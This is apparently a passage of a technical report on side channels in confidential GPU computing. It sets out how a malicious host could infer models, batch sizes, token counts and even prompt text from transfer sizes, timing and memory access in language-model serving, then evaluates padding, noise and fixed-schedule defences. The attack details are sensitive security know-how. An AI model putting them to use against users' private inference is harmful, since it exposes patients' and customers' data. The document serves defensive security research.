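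The result barely depended on the training images. The F1 score was 94.80% when the victim used the same images as those used for the attacker's recordings and 94.00% when it used different ones. At this resolution, the timing seems to reflect the model and very little of the input, which fits the weak results Hunt and colleagues got from total running time.

#### What this means for the host

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on the GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU without a PCIe link. Kernel launches and other calls to the driver delayed the movement of the attacker's own memory pages. The attacker could use these delays to identify language models with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, partly because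 the leak was coarse.

A host cannot copy these methods directly. In the published H100 tests of confidential mode, one VM had the whole GPU, so the host could not run a timing kernel beside it. But if the host can count doorbell writes or changes in a queue once per millisecond, its signal would have about the same resolution as the one that identified 20 language models. This is an inference that assumes submissions remain visible and that their number rises and falls with the number of launches.

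### What blurs the signal

The second assumption is the weaker one, because much modern software avoids submitting kernels one at a time.

CUDA graphs hide the most launch timing from the host, because a single launch starts a whole recorded sequence of kernels. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications as one graph on a B300 in confidential mode. The run took 7.04 seconds, and the CPU and GPU did not synchronise between multiplications. A host would see only when the work began and ended. It could calculate the average time per multiplication, about 73 microseconds, only if it already knew how many there were.

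Graphs still leave some of a language model's activity visible to the host. Yin and Wang profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with graphs turned on and found that it still sent six small copies to the GPU at every decode step. Those copies would let a host follow the steps even if it could not see the layers within them. vLLM can also record a step as several smaller graphs, which would leave a few launches per step.

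Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one, so the observer sees their total duration and variation in any single layer is harder to detect. Gu, Levine and colleagues suggest using fewer, longer kernels as a defence against their attack, but warn that rewriting a program this way takes a lot of work, especially when it depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

Combining kernels also saves customers time, especially in confidential mode, where each launch takes longer. But when Yang and colleagues kept the total amount of computation constant and merged it step by step into a single kernel, the time needed to launch that kernel rose sharply. An intermediate number of kernels was fastest, so a program tuned for speed would probably still make more than one launch.

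Asynchronous work also makes timing harder for the host to interpret. When the CPU runs far ahead of the GPU, submissions arrive in a burst and their timing reveals little about the kernels. When the CPU is slower, completions follow its pace instead of the GPU's. If a program uses several streams at once, the host would also have to match each completion to its submission.

Concurrent requests are probably the hardest for an attacker to separate. A busy server combines requests from many people into one batch, and each kernel processes the whole batch. In the Telekine experiment, the attack's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 41.0% when only 60% of a batch came from the main class. Behind Bars assumes one request at a time. With larger batches, an attacker might see several answers end at different times but could not tell whose they were.

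Unrelated programs also interfere with a co-tenant's measurements. When Kim and colleagues ran other programs on the GPU, their average F1 score fell to 85.87% if the amount of extra activity matched that in the attacker's training recordings, and to as low as 50.16% if it differed. Song and colleagues, who timed memory traffic from a second GPU, got no usable signal from a production serving system whose transfers came in bursts. Unrelated programs are less of a problem for a host, because it knows which GPU and shared pages belong to each VM, but it still can't separate the requests inside one VM.

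### Whether slower submissions help an observer

Confidential mode spaces kernel launches further apart. Yang and colleagues found that on their H100, the average launch took 1.42 times as long in confidential mode, the wait between launches was 1.43 times as long, and kernels spent 2.32 times as long in the queue. The kernels themselves ran at nearly the same speed. In this mode, copies within one CUDA context also run one at a time, as Yin and Wang showed on newer GPUs.

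This probably makes events easier to separate, although neither group tested it. Launches that are further apart are easier to count, particularly for a host that checks memory only at intervals. The order of copies is also clearer when they can't overlap. Even asynchronous copies block the CPU until they finish, so the program has less opportunity to overlap operations.

Changes that restore a server's speed in confidential mode may also make its timing reveal more. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still being returned. Yin and Wang found that turning off this overlap recovered 57% of the speed that a language model on a B300 had lost in confidential mode. With the overlap off, the server computes a step, copies about 512 bytes back to the VM and waits for them before continuing. An observer would recognise the boundaries between these steps much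 more easily than those between overlapping steps.

However, separating two kernels is easier than timing them accurately. The extra delay comes from the CPU and the host's own software, and varies between launches. If the GPU runs out of work, the gaps between completions include this delay as well as the kernel's duration. Only an observer who sees both submissions and completions could subtract the delay. Slower submissions would therefore probably help a host count steps or recognise a model more than they would help it detect the small timing differences that a Telekine-style attack needs.

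The effect may also be smaller on newer systems. Yin and Wang ran a language model on the B300 without CUDA graphs, so the CPU launched each kernel separately. This slowed the model equally with confidential mode on and off, which suggests that the mode added little time to each launch. If so, the wider spacing that Yang and colleagues measured may be partly due to their H100 and its software.

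## Inferring batch sizes and token counts in language-model serving

A language-model server repeats the same short cycle while it has requests to answer. CUDA graphs can hide the kernels inside a cycle, but data still has to reach the GPU at the start and return at the end. Some of that data comes in arrays with one entry per token or per request, so the host could use the array sizes to infer how many requests the server is handling and how much text goes in and out.

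No published experiment appears to have read batch sizes or token counts from a bounce buffer. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), lists side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation as one of six open problems. The array sizes below come from vLLM's code and documentation and from one study run in confidential mode, and the token counts are calculations.

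### What crosses the link in one step

Each cycle, or step, begins on the CPU, where a scheduler chooses which requests to work on and prepares the arrays that the GPU needs. The GPU then runs the whole model and picks, or samples, one new token for each request. Those tokens return to the CPU, which converts them to text for the user. In the simplest case, the GPU processes a request's whole prompt in its first step and only its latest token in each later step.

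The GPU receives each token as an identifier, its row number in the vocabulary. It also needs data showing which request each token belongs to and where that request's KV cache is. Most of the arrays that hold this information are listed in vLLM's *ModelRunner prepare inputs*, a guide to the version for Huawei's Ascend chips, and *input batch*, a reference page for the standard version. vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, a design document, describes the sampling settings.

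| Array | What it holds | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers | The text to process | One per token |
| Positions | Each token's place in its request | One per token |
| Slot mapping | Where to store each token's KV cache | One per token |
| Sequence lengths | The length of each request so far | One per request |
| Query start locations | Where each request begins in the list of tokens | One per request, plus one |
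| Block table | Where each request's KV cache is in GPU memory | One row per request |
| Sampling settings | Choices such as temperature, which controls randomness | One per request |

Encryption hides an array's entries but not its length, which is the number of entries times a fixed number of bytes. The host could therefore work out the number of entries from the length. Several arrays have the same number of entries, so the host could also check one count against another.

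The host would first have to identify what each transfer is for. Yin and Wang counted 1,138 of the small copies that vLLM makes six times per step, so their profile covers about 190 steps. The four groups of copies they list total 4,218, or about 22 per step, though some may have moved data within the GPU rather than across the link. The same code runs at every step, so the transfers should follow a fairly regular pattern that the host could learn by running vLLM itself.

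### From bytes to tokens

PyTorch stores integers in eight bytes by default. At that size, the token identifiers for a 1,000-token prompt take up 8,000 bytes, and a step that serves 32 requests returns 256 bytes. vLLM's sampling code instead converts the chosen tokens to four-byte integers, according to a code comment "to reduce the tensor size", and stores one row per request. hungchun0201's *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* shows that the CPU's copy of the input identifiers also uses four bytes per identifier.

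| Data | At 8 bytes per identifier | At 4 bytes per identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 8,000 bytes | 4,000 bytes |
| New tokens for 32 requests | 256 bytes | 128 bytes |

A measurement in confidential mode supports the smaller figure for returned tokens. Yin and Wang ran 128 requests at once on a B300 and reported that each step returned about 512 bytes, or four bytes per request. They measured this inside the VM, and the host would see the encrypted version.

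A host that assumed eight bytes per token would underestimate every count by half. It could avoid this mistake by reading vLLM's public code, or by waiting until only one request was running and checking the size of the data returned. It would still need to know that the customer was using vLLM.

Copies this small all take about the same time, so to infer the batch size the host would have to read the length of each message in the bounce buffer. If the driver rounded every length up to a multiple of 256 bytes, a return for one request would be as long as a return for 64.

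Extra data could also mislead the host. According to vLLM's *gpu model runner*, the server can return log-probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, along with the tokens. Requesting them makes the step's output larger. The host might mistake the larger output for a bigger batch, or might recognise the extra transfers and learn that someone had requested log-probabilities.

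### Counting steps

Suppose the clinic uses a language model to draft letters, and only one doctor is using it. The GPU returns four bytes per step until the letter is finished. If the host counts 300 returns, the letter is 300 tokens long, including the token that marks its end.

Steps are far enough apart for the host to count them easily. In Yin and Wang's tests with 128 requests, each step took about 27 to 31 milliseconds in confidential mode. A host that checked the buffer once per millisecond would have many chances to notice each return.

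When several people use the server at once, the size of the return gives the number of requests in progress. Suppose three requests join at steps 1, 101 and 151, and the return shrinks by four bytes after step 300. One request has finished, but the host can't tell which, so it knows only that the output was 300, 200 or 150 tokens long. If one request finishes just as another joins, the size doesn't change, although the new prompt should show up in the data going to the GPU.

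The host can calculate the total number of tokens generated more easily than the length of each response. It adds up all the returned bytes and divides by four, without having to match tokens to requests. A competitor might want that total even if it revealed nothing about a particular user.

The host might narrow down the lengths of individual replies by also watching the VM's network traffic, which passes through the host's software. If one user's encrypted reply stops just as the batch shrinks, that user's request is probably the one that finished. This would be harder if all users shared one connection to the server.

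### What batching does to the count

Real servers have several features that change how array sizes relate to requests.

#### Continuous batching

vLLM does not wait for a whole batch to finish before admitting new requests. According to hungchun0201, consecutive batches share about 95% of their requests. A step can therefore combine a new prompt with the latest tokens of older requests. If 31 requests are generating text when a 1,000-token prompt arrives, the step processes 1,031 tokens, whose identifiers take up 4,124 bytes. The host knows from the previous return that 31 requests were running, so it can subtract 124 bytes and recover the prompt's length. If two prompts arrive together, it learns only their combined length.

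The subtraction could be wrong on servers that prepare steps in advance. AWS's *Async Scheduling and Async Execution* describes a server for Amazon's AI chips that passes each new token to the next step on the chip without sending it through the CPU. On a GPU server that did the same, identifiers would need to cross the link only for new prompts. Amazon's server also schedules one step ahead, so it may run an extra step after a reply ends, which would make the host's count one too high.

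#### Chunked prefill and prefix caching

A long prompt can delay the next token for other requests, so many servers split it into chunks. Suppose a server processes at most 512 tokens per step and 31 requests are already generating text. A 1,000-token prompt would cross to the GPU in chunks of 481, 481 and 38 tokens. A host that knew the limit could add the chunks to get the prompt's length. On a busy server, though, other prompts would fill the rest of the third step, and the host would see 512 tokens in every step without knowing where one prompt ended and another began.

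The returned tokens may also include some that the server never uses. vLLM's code keeps a list of requests whose returned values are invalid, probably because it samples a token for every request in the batch, even when a prompt is only partly processed. The host could then infer the number of requests in the batch from the size of the return, but would slightly overestimate the amount of generated text if it added up the bytes.

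Prefix caching hides part of a prompt's length from the host. AWS's *Prefill Processing* describes how a server can keep the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. If the clinic puts the same 600 tokens of instructions before every request and the server caches them in full groups of 16, the server can reuse 592 of them. For a 1,000-token prompt, the host would then see a transfer sized for the remaining 408 tokens. The host could add the 592 back if it knew the instructions. An unexpectedly short transfer might also reveal that someone had recently sent the same document.

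#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by guessing several tokens with little compute and having the main model check them together. With three guesses per step, each step produces one to four tokens, so a reply that takes 100 steps is between 100 and 400 tokens long.

If the server returns only the accepted tokens, the size of the return would change with how predictable the text is. A server that always returns four four-byte slots per request would send 16 bytes for each one, whether the model accepted all the guesses or none.

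Research on network traffic shows how much the number of tokens produced in each step can reveal. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reports that attackers who monitored these counts could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. At a low randomness setting, they were over 75% accurate with all four speculative methods tested. At a higher setting, the lowest accuracy was 24%, compared with 2% for guessing.

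#### Padding and fixed buffers

A CUDA graph works only for the batch size at which the server recorded it. Servers record graphs for selected sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so 27 requests might run as 32. vLLM tracks token counts before and after padding separately. The host sees the padded sizes if vLLM pads the arrays on the CPU, but the exact sizes if it adds the padding on the GPU.

The size of the returned tokens probably reveals the exact number of requests, since vLLM returns one row per request. At four bytes each, 27 requests would return 108 bytes, even if the graph had room for 32. Yin and Wang's figure of about 512 bytes for 128 requests can't confirm this, because the graph may have been recorded for exactly 128 requests, in which case the size would be the same with or without padding.

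Fixed-size transfers would hide more from the host. vLLM allocates its CPU arrays in advance for the largest number of requests it will accept. If it copied a whole array each time, the transfer size would never change, but if it copied only the part in use, the size would vary with the batch. The size of the block table could reveal the number of requests but not their lengths if vLLM copied one full row per request. For example, if every row had room for 8,192 tokens in blocks of 16, with four bytes per block, each row would take up 2,048 bytes regardless of the request's length.

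A newer vLLM design may remove some of these transfers. According to a vLLM post, *Model Runner V2* prepares more of the input on the GPU. The text of a new prompt must still cross at least once, but the GPU could compute many positions and lengths itself. The design document also mentions UVA, a CUDA feature that gives the CPU and GPU a shared address space. If the GPU fetched data this way in confidential mode, the host might see whole pages move. A 4,096-byte page holds 1,024 four-byte token identifiers, so prompts of 100 and 1,000 tokens could look identical.

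### What a KV-cache transfer reveals

The KV cache normally stays on the GPU. Some servers move part of it to main memory when the GPU runs short of space, or keep it there for reuse. These transfers are much larger than the identifiers and would give a second way to count tokens.

For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to relate the token to later ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

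2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The cache for 1,000 tokens therefore takes 131,072,000 bytes, or 32,768 times as much as their identifiers. At the 9.64 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for large copies, copying it would take about 13.6 milliseconds. A timing error of 1% would change the estimate by ten tokens, so the host could get a useful token count for these transfers from timing alone, without reading their lengths.

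The host learns the total count of these numbers from the size of the key matrix when the model loads, so it doesn't need to know how a layer divides them among heads.

vLLM stores the cache in blocks, which limits the precision. *Inside vLLM*, an introduction on vLLM's website, gives a default block size of 16 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, one block across all 32 layers takes up 2,097,152 bytes. A request with 1,000 tokens needs 63 blocks, as does any request with 993 to 1,008 tokens. If the server moved whole blocks, the host would know the length to within 16 tokens. This length covers the prompt and the reply so far, because both are in the cache.

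#### How regular the swaps are

The PipeLLM study by Tan and colleagues found that servers move the cache in two main patterns. In request-wise swapping, the server pauses a request and moves out its cache for every layer. It usually pauses the lowest-priority request first and restores it last, so the caches return in reverse order. In layer-wise swapping, the server moves out one layer's cache for all the requests in a batch, then restores the layers in the same order they left.

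Request-wise swapping would reveal more about individual users than layer-wise swapping. If the host could separate the transfers, the size of each would reveal the length of one conversation. The cache does not change while a request is paused, so it should return at the same size. The host could use the matching sizes and the predictable order to follow one paused request among several. A layer-wise transfer would reveal only the total number of tokens in the batch, at 4,096 bytes per token for each layer of Llama 3 8B.

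PipeLLM predicted the order of these swaps in vLLM with nearly 100% success on an H100 in confidential mode, though it ran inside the VM, where it had more information than the host would.

PipeLLM also sends one-byte dummy messages to make the encryption counters match again when its advance encryption has skipped too far ahead. Tan and colleagues warn that the host could use these messages to tell when the server is swapping and how often PipeLLM's predictions fail, but they leave the security consequences to later research.

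When Tan and colleagues sent requests to OPT-30B slowly, the GPU had enough memory and rarely swapped. A swap therefore suggests that the server is busy, but a lightly used server might reveal no token counts this way.

#### Caches kept for reuse

Yin and Wang tested servers that copy cache blocks to main memory so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. In one test, the server restored 1.1 GiB for each request to Qwen2.5-3B. That model has 36 layers with two key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each token needs 36,864 bytes, so 1.1 GiB would correspond to about 32,000 tokens.

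vLLM's default policy copied out much more than it ever brought back. When Yin and Wang told it to save only blocks that it had seen at least twice, the amount copied out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. They did this for speed, but it would also deprive the host of most of the transfers. With the default policy, the host could estimate how much new text the server had processed. With the filter, a transfer out would mean that some text had appeared more than once.

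As with the weights, the host would have to know the number format and separate one transfer from the next. If each piece on the link is 524,288 bytes, it holds the cache for exactly four Llama 3 8B tokens. In that case, 250 pieces could be one request of 1,000 tokens or two shorter ones.

### Token counts measured in other settings

Two attacks published in 2026 estimated token counts from indirect measurements. Neither used confidential mode, and both attackers were co-tenants with far less access than the host.

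Nazaraliyev and colleagues' PAGE404 attack on the GH200 estimated the length of the victim's prompt from delays in moving memory pages. After about 256 accesses to a 64 KB page, the GPU signals the driver to move it. The attacker brings one of their own pages close to this threshold, triggers the move and times it.

The average error of 4.6 tokens is less than half a percent of a 1,000-token prompt but nearly a quarter of a 20-token one. The attacker and victim ran in separate containers with their own slices of the GPU but shared a driver. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's VM, so a host would have to adapt the method to watch the driver's activity from outside, through the doorbell or shared memory.

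The attack by Song and colleagues measures how long a victim's GPU keeps writing to main memory. This duration had a correlation of 0.99 with output length when the researchers fixed the length of each reply, but 0.71 to 0.80 when the model generated until it stopped on its own. A simpler measure, how busy the GPU was, worked equally well on most models for sorting replies into short, medium and long.

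The attack also needed gaps between requests. With one second or less between them, the attacker saw them as one long reply. When two requests ran at once, the detector found only two periods of activity across 60 requests. A host that could read the size of each return would have less trouble telling requests apart, because a second request would add four bytes.

Song and colleagues also tested what an attacker can infer about the input from the output length. Some models refuse a forbidden question in a sentence or two but answer an allowed one at length, so a short reply can indicate a refusal. On 44 prompts to a small Qwen model, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. On a larger Qwen model, two runs gave 65% and 82%, and a third failed.

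The method did not work on Mistral 7B, which refused only two of 22 forbidden questions. Its replies to the forbidden questions were as long as its replies to the others. For a model that refuses briefly, exact step counts should make refusals easier to detect than the indirect timings Song and colleagues used. An observer would still confuse refusals with other short replies, such as "yes" or a single number.

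### What network traffic reveals about a conversation

Many language-model services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready, in encrypted packets. Anyone on the network path can record the packets' sizes and times. The host of a confidential VM is also on that path, so it can carry out attacks based on this data without observing the GPU.

*Whisper Leak*, another study in Schneier's collection, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. Across 28 models, the attack could often separate a chosen topic from others almost perfectly. In a simulated search with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic, it found 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic for many of the models, without flagging any unrelated ones.

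*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* describes an attack that uses the timing of replies from models with speculative decoding and similar methods. On open-source systems, the attack distinguished topics such as medical advice and coding with over 90% precision.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Its classifiers identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, against 10% for guessing, and the type of prompt, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, against about 17% for guessing. The classifiers chose only among models and prompt types they had trained on. The researchers also kept the prompt fixed when identifying models and the model fixed when identifying prompt types, which makes both tasks easier than they would be in practice.

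These results don't all carry over to the bounce buffer. A network packet can be longer when it contains a longer word, and some attacks use this to reconstruct parts of a reply. On the link from the GPU, every token takes four bytes, so "a" and "pneumonia" would look the same if each were one token. Attacks that depend on word lengths would fail there, but attacks that depend on the number and timing of tokens might work, since the host can see when each token is ready before the network software groups or delays it.

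This difference matters when a service protects its network traffic. If the service sends 20 tokens in one packet, an observer on the internet can't time them individually, but the host could still count 20 returns from the GPU. For an unprotected service, the network traffic is probably the better source for guessing a topic, because the host gets word lengths as well as timing from it and can often tell users apart.

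### Reading prompts through the processor

A malicious host may be able to recover the prompt itself by watching how the confidential VM uses its memory, as two studies did with Intel TDX. Intel's threat model excludes side channels in the processor's internal components, and NVIDIA's guarantees similarly don't cover the size and timing of transfers.

#### TDXRay

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues attacked tokenisation, the step that converts a prompt into identifiers. The software looks up pieces of text in a table in the VM's memory. The host can't read the table, but the entries the software touches depend on the prompt.

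TDX lets the host temporarily block pages of the VM's memory, for example to move them. Hornetz and colleagues used this to block the table's pages and log each attempt to access one. They then probed the processor's cache, which holds recently used data, to find which 64-byte part of the page the software had accessed. From this they could usually work out which token it had looked up.

The attacker first has to find the table. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 pages. The researchers located them by sending about 4,000 prompts made of repeated tokens and watching which pages the software used. This took about six hours, but the positions then stayed the same until the program restarted.

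After that, the attack needed only one recording per prompt. In a test on 500 questions, another language model picked out each prompt from the recovered fragments. The average similarity to the original text was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and more than half the prompts were recovered exactly. The attack also recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of invented customer profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. Tokenisation under attack took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama 3.2, which a user would hardly notice.

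The researchers ran the language model on the CPU, using llama.cpp in a VM with one processor core. They argue that the attack would also work if the model ran on a GPU, because tokenisation normally stays on the CPU. This is persuasive, since the attack uses nothing from the later computation, but they did not test a GPU server. A larger server would be noisier, and different tokenisation software would require a new analysis of its table. The attacker also has to know the vocabulary, which is public for most open models, and be able to send prompts during the search.

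Even with those conditions, there is better evidence that a host could learn what users are asking by this route than by any attack on the bounce buffer. TDXRay recovered the words of prompts, while perfect measurements of every transfer described above would give only their length.

#### SparSEEty

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both prompts and replies without sending the victim any prompts. They attacked software that saves time by skipping parts of the model. In many models, most neurons in a feed-forward layer output zero for any given token, so the software doesn't load the weights that would multiply those zeros, and the weights it does load depend on the token.

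The host supplies the VM's virtual disk and can see when the VM reads the weights from it. Jo and colleagues found the weights in the VM's private memory by watching which pages it used next. They then blocked selected pages to learn which neurons were active. To turn the pattern of active neurons into text, they ran their own copy of the model, tried the most likely next words in order, and kept the first one that produced the same pattern.

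Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover the text with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needs the base model's weights. The attack also worked when the victim had added a small private modification to a public model, but it then required watching 400 neurons.

This attack applies to models running on the CPU, where the host can detect the use of individual memory pages. On a GPU in confidential mode, the firewall blocks the host from accessing the weights once they have loaded. A server that kept some weights in main memory and fetched them only when needed would partly expose their use again, because the host could observe the fetches crossing the bounce buffer. Some large models divide the weights in each layer into groups called experts, and each token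 uses only a few of them. If the server fetched missing experts on demand, the number of transfers would depend on the text. The experts in a layer are usually all the same size, so the host would learn how many the server had fetched but could not tell from their sizes which ones.

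## Padding, noise and fixed schedules as defences

The host learns about a secret from encrypted traffic only if the traffic changes with the secret. If a server sent blocks of the same size at the same times for every input, the host could record them all and still not know the input. Researchers call this data-oblivious behaviour.

*Visor* (Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system for analysing private video in the cloud, gives a test for whether a record of the server's activity leaks private information about the video. The test starts with a list of what is public, such as the software and the video format. The record reveals nothing about the video beyond that list if someone who knows only the list can write a fake record that no practical attacker can tell from the real one.

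Four methods bring a system closer to passing this test:

- Padding adds meaningless data so that messages of different lengths look alike.
- Constant-time handling makes an operation take equally long for every input, usually as long as the slowest one.
- Random noise varies sizes or times so that a single observation is less reliable.
- A fixed schedule sends messages at set times and fills the gaps with dummy ones.

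### Padding a prompt to the next power of two

Suppose the clinic's language model receives a prompt of 1,025 tokens, and the server pads every prompt to the next power of two. The server then sends 2,048 token identifiers to the GPU, which take 8,192 bytes instead of 4,100. The host learns only that the prompt had between 1,025 and 2,048 tokens.

If a server accepts up to 8,192 tokens and pads each prompt to the next power of two, there are 14 possible padded lengths, or buckets (1, 2, 4 and so on). A prompt's bucket reveals at most log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Its exact length could reveal up to 13 bits. The smallest buckets protect very little, since the two-token bucket contains only prompts of exactly two tokens. A sensible server would therefore set a minimum padded length of perhaps 256 tokens.

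Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, measured how much a prompt's exact length reveals to an attacker who has a list of 20,000 real chatbot prompts and wants to know which one a user sent. Knowing the length in bytes narrowed the list to the equivalent of about 47 prompts, and to about two for prompts over 500 bytes. Grouping lengths into 14 buckets would leave the equivalent of at least 1,400. Their system hides which table entries a tokeniser reads, so it complements these defences but does not cover PCIe traffic.

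An extra 4,092 bytes take less than half a microsecond to send at the 11.26 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured for sustained copies to a B300.

Padding the computation adds more overhead than padding the transfer. If the GPU skips the 1,023 padding tokens, it finishes the prompt sooner, and the host can estimate the real length from the time until the first new token returns. To prevent this, the GPU has to process the padding too. That nearly doubles the number of tokens it processes for this prompt, and adds about a third on average if prompt lengths are spread evenly across the bucket.

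Padding replies takes far longer, because the model generates them one token at a time. At roughly 30 milliseconds per token, extending a reply from 1,025 to 2,048 tokens would take another half minute. The user would already have the answer, but the request would still occupy a slot in the batch.

The protection is also weaker in conversations. A chatbot usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the prompt keeps growing, and the host can see when it passes 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

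### Repairs to the driver's own traffic

Gu and colleagues, who examined driver traffic on the H100, recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and pointers of the queues for calls to the GSP, as well as the calls themselves. They also recommend that it encrypt SEC2's command queue, pointer and semaphores, and protect the memory-scrubbing commands better.

The host can easily find the exposed headers because shared memory contains a table of the addresses of all the queue slots. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can find the table by checking the start of every 4,096-byte page for a value that matches the page's address. It can then follow the other entries to each slot.

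Encrypting a header would hide its values but not the fact that they had changed. By watching the slots, the host could still count calls and see how many slots each message fills. To hide this, the driver would have to give every message the same number of slots and add dummy calls. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so another part of the GPU would have to write SEC2's semaphores, or NVIDIA would have to change the hardware.

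Gu and colleagues suggest constant-time handling or random noise for the small memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, which take longer at 4,096 bytes than at 256 or fewer. They do not estimate the overhead of either. Constant-time handling would probably add little delay, since they logged only 4,394 of these transfers in the life of a VM, and even an extra 100 microseconds for each would add up to less than half a second. It would also protect little, because these transfers carry none of the customer's images or text.

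### Why noise wears off

Noise is easier to add than constant-time handling, but an attacker who sees the same event many times can average it out. If the noise is independent each time, the typical error of the average is:

error = spread of the noise ÷ √(number of observations)

Suppose an operation takes 10 microseconds longer for one secret than for another, and the driver adds random delays with a standard deviation of 100 microseconds. A single observation reveals almost nothing about which secret was used. Averaging 100 observations reduces the typical error to 10 microseconds, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 2 microseconds, which is small enough to reveal the difference. If the driver doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many observations, but every operation also slows further.

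Random padding also protects a message less when it is sent repeatedly, because padding can only make it longer. If a server adds a random 0 to 255 bytes to each copy, the shortest copy the host sees will soon be close to the true length. Padding to a fixed bucket size avoids this problem, since the same message always has the same padded length.

Noise protects a model less well than it protects a single input, because the host can observe the model repeatedly. The layers are the same for every request, and a busy server handles thousands of requests. The host can also restart the VM and watch the model load again. An input such as a patient's photograph may be transferred only once. Gu and colleagues do not discuss repeated observations. In the DeepSniffer experiments, which used GPUs without encryption, added noise made the attack less accurate but did not stop it.

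### Telekine: a fixed schedule for all GPU traffic

Hunt and colleagues showed that kernel timing can reveal what is in an image, then designed Telekine to remove that timing signal. Telekine moves the application and the GPU's programming library from the cloud to the customer's own computer, because the protections processors provide for cloud software generally don't cover side channels. On the cloud server, a program called the relay passes encrypted messages to the GPU. The design treats the relay as untrusted, much like the network.

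Telekine then makes the messages independent of the data:

1. **It reduces GPU calls to two kinds, copying data and launching a kernel.** The program sets up its memory and kernels in advance. When it needs to wait for the GPU, Telekine launches a small kernel that increases a counter, and then copies the counter back.
2. **It puts launches and copies in separate streams.** In a single stream, a copy waits for the kernels ahead of it, so the time of the copy would show when they finished.
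3. **It makes all messages of one kind the same size.** Every launch command takes up 320 bytes. Telekine splits or pads copies into blocks, which were 1 MB in the tests.
4. **It sends them by the clock.** For neural networks, it sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and one block in each direction every 30 milliseconds. When there was too little real work, it sent launches that do nothing and dummy blocks.
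5. **It keeps the work in order inside the GPU.** Each block of input carries a tag. A small kernel waits for the right tag before the application's kernel can start, and the host cannot see it waiting.
6. **It collects results whether or not they are ready.** When the application's kernel finishes, another kernel puts the result and a tag in a buffer. The customer's computer fetches a block at every scheduled time and ignores it if the tag is wrong.

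With Telekine, the clinic's 602,112-byte photograph would go out in one block, and its 40 bytes of scores would return in another. The host would see the same traffic whether or not the software ran its slower second network. However, a finished result may have to wait up to 30 milliseconds for the next block.

Hunt and colleagues compared Telekine with an unprotected server that had its own GPU. They measured the classifier results below over a simulated network connection with a 10-millisecond round trip.

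| Workload | Running time, relative to the unprotected server |
|---|---|
| Training three image classifiers | 1.10–1.22 |
| Classifying 1 image at a time | 8.9–13.7 |
| Classifying 64 images at a time | 1.52–1.67 |
| Classifying 256 images at a time | 1.19–1.23 |
| Graph algorithms on one GPU | 1.18–1.29 |
| Graph algorithms on two GPUs | 1.38–1.41 |

Training took about 20% longer for two of the three networks and 10% longer for the third. The fixed schedule accounted for 3 to 6 percentage points of this. The rest came from encryption and from controlling the GPU over a network. Classifying single images slowed the most because the GPU needs only a few milliseconds for each, so the delays make up most of the total time. For ResNet50, the time per image rose from 20 to 273 milliseconds.

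A confidential VM beside the GPU would avoid the network delay, but the application would again run on a processor that the host controls. This setup would need a separate defence against attacks like TDXRay, which recovers prompts from a VM's memory accesses.

No GPU had the protection that Telekine requires, so Hunt and colleagues used AMD GPUs without a confidential mode and simulated part of that protection's overhead by decrypting launch commands in the relay. Their largest model was under 100 MB. The 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B would take about eight minutes to load at one 1 MB block every 30 milliseconds. A practical version would need a faster schedule for loading. The host could then see when a model was loading, but would learn little else if the server also padded the total size.

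Even with Telekine, the host can see how long the whole job runs unless the customer disguises it. The host can also tell neural networks from graph algorithms, because the graph programs sent only 32 launches every 15 milliseconds. A busy application could also, in principle, delay the scheduled copies, because Telekine's encryption kernels shared the GPU with the application. Hunt and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests, and it should be less of a problem on an H100, whose copy engines have their own encryption hardware.

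### Visor: hiding how much is in a video

Poddar and colleagues dealt with a narrower problem. In their video system, the CPU finds moving objects in each frame and sends a picture of each to the GPU, which classifies it. Even with encryption, the host could count the pictures to learn how many people or cars were in view.

Visor takes the same number of pictures from every frame, adding dummies when there are too few real objects, and scales them all to the same size. It puts them in a buffer and sorts them so that the real pictures leave first. The sort follows the same steps whatever the buffer contains. At a fixed rate, such as once per frame, Visor sends a set number of pictures to the GPU, which classifies them all, including the dummies.

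Suppose Visor sends three pictures per frame, and three frames contain zero, four and one objects. After the first frame, Visor sends three dummies. After the second, it sends three real pictures and holds the fourth. After the third, it sends the held picture, the new one and a dummy. The host sees three pictures each time.

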